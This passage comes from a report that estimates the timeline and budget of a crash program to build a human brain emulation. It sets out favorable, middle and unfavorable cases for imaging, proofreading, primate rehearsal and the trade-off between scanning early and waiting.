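An emulation program could find some of its staff the same way. Chip factories run large numbers of electron microscopes, and medical laboratories process more than 100,000 samples a day. A five-year human scan would start only about 660 blocks of tissue a day. But no industry employs thousands of people who know how to turn a connectome into a working model. The nearest equivalent is a few academic groups, and their largest project so far, FlyWire, involved about 300 people.

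## A worked schedule and budget

Under middling assumptions, a crash program that began in December 2026 would take about 26 years and cost about $162 billion to build a generic human brain emulation that can learn. Favorable assumptions cut this to 14 years and $37 billion, while unfavorable ones raise it to 55 years and $872 billion. These totals are this report's own calculations, based on published figures where they exist and guesses elsewhere.

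### What has to come first

Four pieces of work can start at once. The table gives published estimates of how long each will take and the number of years each case assumes.

| Work | Published estimates | Favorable | Middle | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated insect emulation | 3–8 years | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Near-automatic tracing | 3–5 years | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Structure-to-function prediction | 2–10 years | 2 | 6 | 10 |
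| First mouse map | 3–15 years | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Slowest of the four | | 3 | 6 | 10 |

Animals with under a million neurons come first because researchers can record from most of the brain. According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, this lets them find out by experiment which biological details an emulation needs. That work is unfinished even for the fly. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body that walks and grooms itself, but the model can't form memories because it has no plasticity rules.

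The favorable case for the mouse map matches Payne's December 2024 prediction that barcoding could produce one within five years. The unfavorable case falls within the 10 to 15 years that Wellcome set as a goal in 2023, and it equals the planned length of the American mapping program, according to NIH's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*.

The rest has to happen mostly in order:

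years = slowest of the four + mouse emulation + primate rehearsal + human scan + fitting and testing

A mouse emulation needs a map and a way to predict how the mapped neurons behave. The primate rehearsal needs a method that works in mice, and the human scan needs a final list of molecules to label. In the middle and unfavorable cases, predicting neurons' behavior from their structure is therefore on the longest chain of dependent steps, and the program would not finish sooner with faster tracing or an earlier mouse map.

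There is no good evidence on how long it takes to get from a mouse map to a working mouse emulation. The three cases assume 2, 4 and 10 years, which puts the emulation in 2031, 2036 or 2046. The middle date matches Schons's optimistic estimate of the mid-2030s.

Much other work can proceed alongside this chain, including experiments on plasticity and building microscope factories. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Dalrymple said he would spend a first $1 billion on two ways of labeling membrane proteins, an X-ray beamline for brain imaging, organoids, assembly lines for microscopes and a finished worm emulation, all at the same time.

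### Delays that money can't remove

Some experiments take a fixed amount of time. Schons's insect budget pays for 50 whole-brain recordings over three years, so the favorable case leaves no time to recover from a setback. He would also review the plan for structure-to-function studies after the first 10, 25 and 50 animals, so laboratories couldn't record them all at once. Stanford's new project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain plans to spend five years collecting data, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026).

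Lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature. The middle case assumes 40 rounds of plasticity experiments at five a year, which take eight years and fit within the ten needed to finish the mouse. The unfavorable case assumes 100 rounds at four a year, which take 25 years and delay the program by five.

The time needed to test learning also depends on the emulation's speed. If the emulation runs in real time, testing whether it keeps a memory for a year takes a year. At the speed of the Fudan model, 1/120th of real time, the same test would take 120 years.

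Specialists take years to train. If each of the 500 people who now work on emulation trained one newcomer every two years, there would be 5,000 of them after 6.6 years:

2 × log₂(5,000 ÷ 500) = 6.6

Hiring from neighboring fields would be faster, but the newcomers would still have to learn crafts such as preparing tissue by hand.

The microscopes are a bigger manufacturing problem than their price suggests. Companies probably build only a few hundred research light-sheet and confocal microscopes a year. If they started at 300 a year and doubled production every year, the time to build N of them would be

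years = log₂(1 + N ÷ 300)

| Microscopes | Case | Years to build |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | Favorable | 5.8 |
| 120,000 | Middle | 8.6 |
| 900,000 | Unfavorable | 11.6 |

In the favorable case, the scan of a human brain with fixed synapses begins after just six years, so factories would have to start work almost immediately, before anyone knew which design was best. In the middle case, they could wait about four years but would still have to start before the program had a mouse emulation.

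X-ray beamlines might take longer. NSLS-II, a synchrotron on Long Island, took about five years to build, from 2009 to 2014. There is no good estimate of how many such machines the world could build at once. A participant in Dalrymple's dialogue suggested comparing the program's equipment with the most advanced chip-making machines, which cost about $100 million each. The Dutch company ASML makes about 50 of those a year. At that rate, 300 beamlines would take six years and 1,800 would take 36.

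None of the cases allows for interruptions in funding. Several American connectome teams lost federal grants in 2025 because they worked with Harvard (The Transmitter, *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*). A team that breaks up for a year may take much longer than a year to rebuild.

### Rehearsing on a primate

A method that works on the mouse could still fail on long human axons or on tissue that has to be stored for years. A marmoset, a small monkey, has a brain of about 8 cubic centimeters, 16 times the volume of a mouse's. A macaque's is about 90 cubic centimeters. At the same price per cubic millimeter as the human scan, scanning a marmoset brain would cost 0.7 percent as much and a macaque brain 7.5 percent.

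Current work on primates is far less detailed. The Allen Institute's *Projects launch to map brain connections in mouse and macaque* describes a plan to trace the long-range connections of hundreds of thousands of macaque neurons, out of more than 6 billion.

The favorable and middle cases use a marmoset. With a tenth of the middle case's microscopes, scanning its brain would take about four months:

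5 years × 0.0067 ÷ 0.1 = 0.33 years

Nearly all of the three years in that case would go to modeling the animal and working out what the scan had missed. The unfavorable case assumes the marmoset proves too different from a person, so it uses a macaque.

The team could also practice on parts of a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* lists partial human connectomes among the projects that would cost about $1 billion. Mapping part of a brain would test how human tissue takes the stains, but not whether software can follow an axon from one end of the brain to the other.

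### The inputs

Every case assumes five imaging passes, enough to label ten proteins, and a human scan that takes five years. A microscope costs $250,000, plus an assumed 10 percent a year for maintenance. One technician, at $150,000 a year, looks after six of them. Each microscope therefore costs $500,000 over the scan:

$250,000 + $125,000 + ($150,000 × 5 ÷ 6) = $500,000

| Input | Favorable | Middle | Unfavorable |
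|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope-years per pass | 16,000 | 120,000 | 900,000 |
| Proofreading speed, relative to PATHFINDER | 84 times | 27 times | 7.5 times |
| Segmentation | $2 billion | $9 billion | $84 billion |
| Storage | $2 billion | $16 billion | $16 billion |
| Thickness of each piece of tissue | 1 mm | 0.3 mm | 0.05 mm |
| Neuron measurements | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Rounds of neuron experiments | 12 in 1 year | 40 in 8 years | 100 in 25 years |

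The favorable case assumes imaging at LICONN's level of detail and ExA-SPIM's pace, the unfavorable case assumes the pace LICONN has reached, and the middle case is halfway between those speeds on a logarithmic scale. At that middle speed, one microscope images 10 cubic millimeters a year. *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* gives Eon's current rate as one cubic millimeter of mouse brain a month for its whole array of microscopes. In the middle case, a single microscope would therefore have to image almost as much as Eon's array does now, while also recording labeled proteins.

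At $150,000 per person-year, proofreading a human brain at PATHFINDER's speed would cost $1.34 trillion. Estimates of the improvement PATHFINDER itself made range from 27-fold to 84-fold. The favorable case assumes a further 84-fold improvement, and the middle case a further 27-fold improvement. Both require a freeze that lets specialized software keep improving. The unfavorable case uses only today's tools but assumes that the savings from each multiply in full.

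The middle case also assumes that computing prices halve every four years until the scan, while the unfavorable case assumes that they stop falling. The program employs 5,000 researchers for the primate rehearsal, the tests of learning, and the fitting and testing of the human model. Each researcher costs $300,000 a year, including laboratory costs. The totals exclude the researchers' cost during the five-year human scan, and keeping all of them on would add $7.5 billion to each case. Computers to run one emulation add $0.7 billion a year once there is a human model to test.

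### The three cases

This table covers the least demanding goal, an emulation of a generic brain with fixed synapses. Proofreading and computing happen during the scan, so they add no years to the schedule.

| Phase | Favorable | Middle | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect, tracing and prediction | 3 years, $0.2 billion | 6 years, $0.7 billion | 10 years, $6 billion |
| Mouse maps and emulation | 2 years, $1 billion | 4 years, $3 billion | 10 years, $10 billion |
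| Primate rehearsal | 1 year, $1.7 billion | 3 years, $5.4 billion | 5 years, $63 billion |
| Human tissue preparation and imaging | 5 years, $8.2 billion | 5 years, $61 billion | 5 years, $455 billion |
| Proofreading | $16 billion | $50 billion | $180 billion |
| Storage and segmentation | $4 billion | $25 billion | $100 billion |
| Fitting and testing the human model | 1 year, $2.2 billion | 3 years, $6.6 billion | 10 years, $22 billion |
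| Total | 12 years, $33 billion | 21 years, $152 billion | 40 years, $836 billion |

The other two finish lines add work to these totals:

| Addition or total | Favorable | Middle | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron experiments on plasticity | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | 5 years' wait, $10 billion |
| Tests of learning in animals | 1 year, $1.5 billion | 2 years, $3 billion | 5 years, $15 billion |
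| Tests of learning in the human model | 1 year, $2.2 billion | 3 years, $6.6 billion | 5 years, $11 billion |
| Generic brain that learns | 14 years, $37 billion | 26 years, $162 billion | 55 years, $872 billion |
| Tests that one individual's memories survive | 1 year, $2.2 billion | 3 years, $6.6 billion | 8 years, $18 billion |
| Emulation of a particular person | 15 years, $39 billion | 29 years, $169 billion | 63 years, $890 billion |

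In the unfavorable case, the cost of the animal tests includes researchers' pay during the five-year wait. The program would produce an emulated brain with fixed synapses in 2038, 2047 or 2066, depending on the case. An emulation that learns would follow in 2040, 2052 or 2081, and an emulation of a particular person in 2041, 2055 or 2089.

The choice of finish line has little effect on the cost, because all three need the same scan, but it has a large effect on the date. The totals exclude overruns. With a 60 percent overrun, the average for aerospace projects, the middle case for a brain that learns would cost about $260 billion.

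The years for fitting and testing the human model are guesses, since nobody has fitted a model to a complete mammalian brain. The table uses the cost of the computers needed to run one emulation as a placeholder for the cost of fitting, which could be many times higher. It leaves out antibodies for a whole human brain, because there is no good estimate of their cost, and the education that a generic brain might need before it could do useful work.

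The cases also exclude the chance that the program never succeeds, for example because a scan can't capture something essential. Sandberg left this out of his model too, because he thought nobody could estimate the probability.

### Which inputs matter most

The middle case for a generic brain that learns takes 26 years and costs $162 billion. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

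| Input | Range | Total cost | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging speed | 16,000 to 900,000 microscope-years per pass | $110 billion to $550 billion | 26 |
| Proofreading speed | 84 to 7.5 times PATHFINDER's | $128 billion to $292 billion | 26 |
| Proofreading, no better than PATHFINDER | | $1.45 trillion | 26 |
| Proteins labeled | 2 to 30 | $114 billion to $282 billion | 26 |
| Neuron experiments | 1 million in 12 rounds to 100 million in 100 rounds | $161 billion to $194 billion | 26 to 41 |
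| Structure-to-function prediction | 2 to 10 years | About $162 billion | 25 to 30 |
| Mouse emulation | 2 to 10 years | $160 billion to $169 billion | 24 to 32 |

Imaging and proofreading account for most of the cost but don't affect the finish date, provided the program can build the microscopes and hire the staff in time. The biology mainly affects the date. If plasticity takes 100 rounds of experiments to work out, the program finishes 15 years later and costs $32 billion more, mostly to pay researchers while they wait.

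Proofreading is the input most likely to make the program unaffordable. Truckenbrodt, who worked on E11 Bio's barcoding system, estimates that mapping one neuron currently takes 30 hours of manual work. The middle case assumes 28 seconds per neuron. Even the favorable case requires 106,000 person-years of proofreading, slightly more than Wellcome's estimate for a mouse brain.

### What a bigger budget would buy

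The simplest way to turn money into time is to buy more microscopes. Halving the scan from 5 years to 2.5 would take 240,000 of them instead of 120,000, at an extra cost of $30 billion. Maintenance and wages would stay the same, because each microscope would run for half as long. In general,

extra cost = $30 billion × (5 ÷ years of scanning − 1)

| Scan time | Microscopes | Extra cost | Price of each further year saved |
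|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 120,000 | None | |
| 2.5 years | 240,000 | $30 billion | $12 billion |
| 15 months | 480,000 | $90 billion | $48 billion |
| 9 months | 770,000 | $162 billion | Over $150 billion |

Doubling the budget from $162 billion to $324 billion would therefore shorten the program by only about four years, from 26 to 22. Proofreading would need about 420,000 people instead of 66,000 to keep up.

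Research is a cheaper place to try to save time. In the middle case, work on the insect, the mouse, tracing, prediction and plasticity costs less than $5 billion combined. A second, independent set of teams for all of it would cost about as much again. If that saved even one year, it would be a better buy than more microscopes. It would also make a single mistake less likely to stop the program. But Schons warns that the work has dozens of interdependent steps, so a third or fourth set of teams would probably save much less time.

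### Scanning early or waiting

The program could also save time by scanning a human brain before finishing the animal work. In the middle case for a brain that learns, the mouse emulation is ready after 10 years, but the human scan doesn't start until year 15, after the tests of learning and the primate rehearsal. Scanning during those five years would move the finish from year 26 to year 21.

If the rehearsal then showed that the scan was inadequate, the team would scan a second brain from year 15 and finish in year 26, the same year it would have finished by waiting. The failed scan would have used up a donor's brain, and the second would cost about $136 billion for imaging, tracing and computing, including new microscopes because the first set would have worn out.

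If p is the chance that the early scan fails, then

cost per year saved = $136 billion × p ÷ (5 × (1 − p))

Each year saved by scanning early costs on average $7 billion at a 20 percent chance of failure, $27 billion at 50 percent, and $109 billion at 80 percent. Doubling the number of microscopes costs $12 billion per year saved, so scanning early is cheaper only if the chance of failure is below about 30 percent. A chance that low seems too optimistic for a program that has emulated a mouse but not yet a primate.

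The odds matter less if the team can repair the first scan. If the only problem were a missing label and the stored gels could still take new antibodies, another pass would cost $12 billion and take a year, so scanning early would still save four years. The team would have to start again with another brain if the resolution were poor, fibers were torn or the tissue were badly preserved.

In Dalrymple's dialogue, Sandberg describes the same choice: a program can rush in and probably have to redo a lot, or work carefully and pay running costs for longer. He says the right balance depends on how hard the problem is, which nobody knows at the start. A sensible compromise is to build the microscopes early, use the first few thousand on animals and small pieces of human brain, and decide about the full scan after the first primate results. Google Research recommends a similar approach for the mouse,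 starting with a small part of the brain while the technology improves, as geneticists did with the genome.

Waiting is much better if the goal is to emulate a particular person. If the scan of a chosen scientist fails, no other brain has the same memories, whereas a generic program can find another donor.
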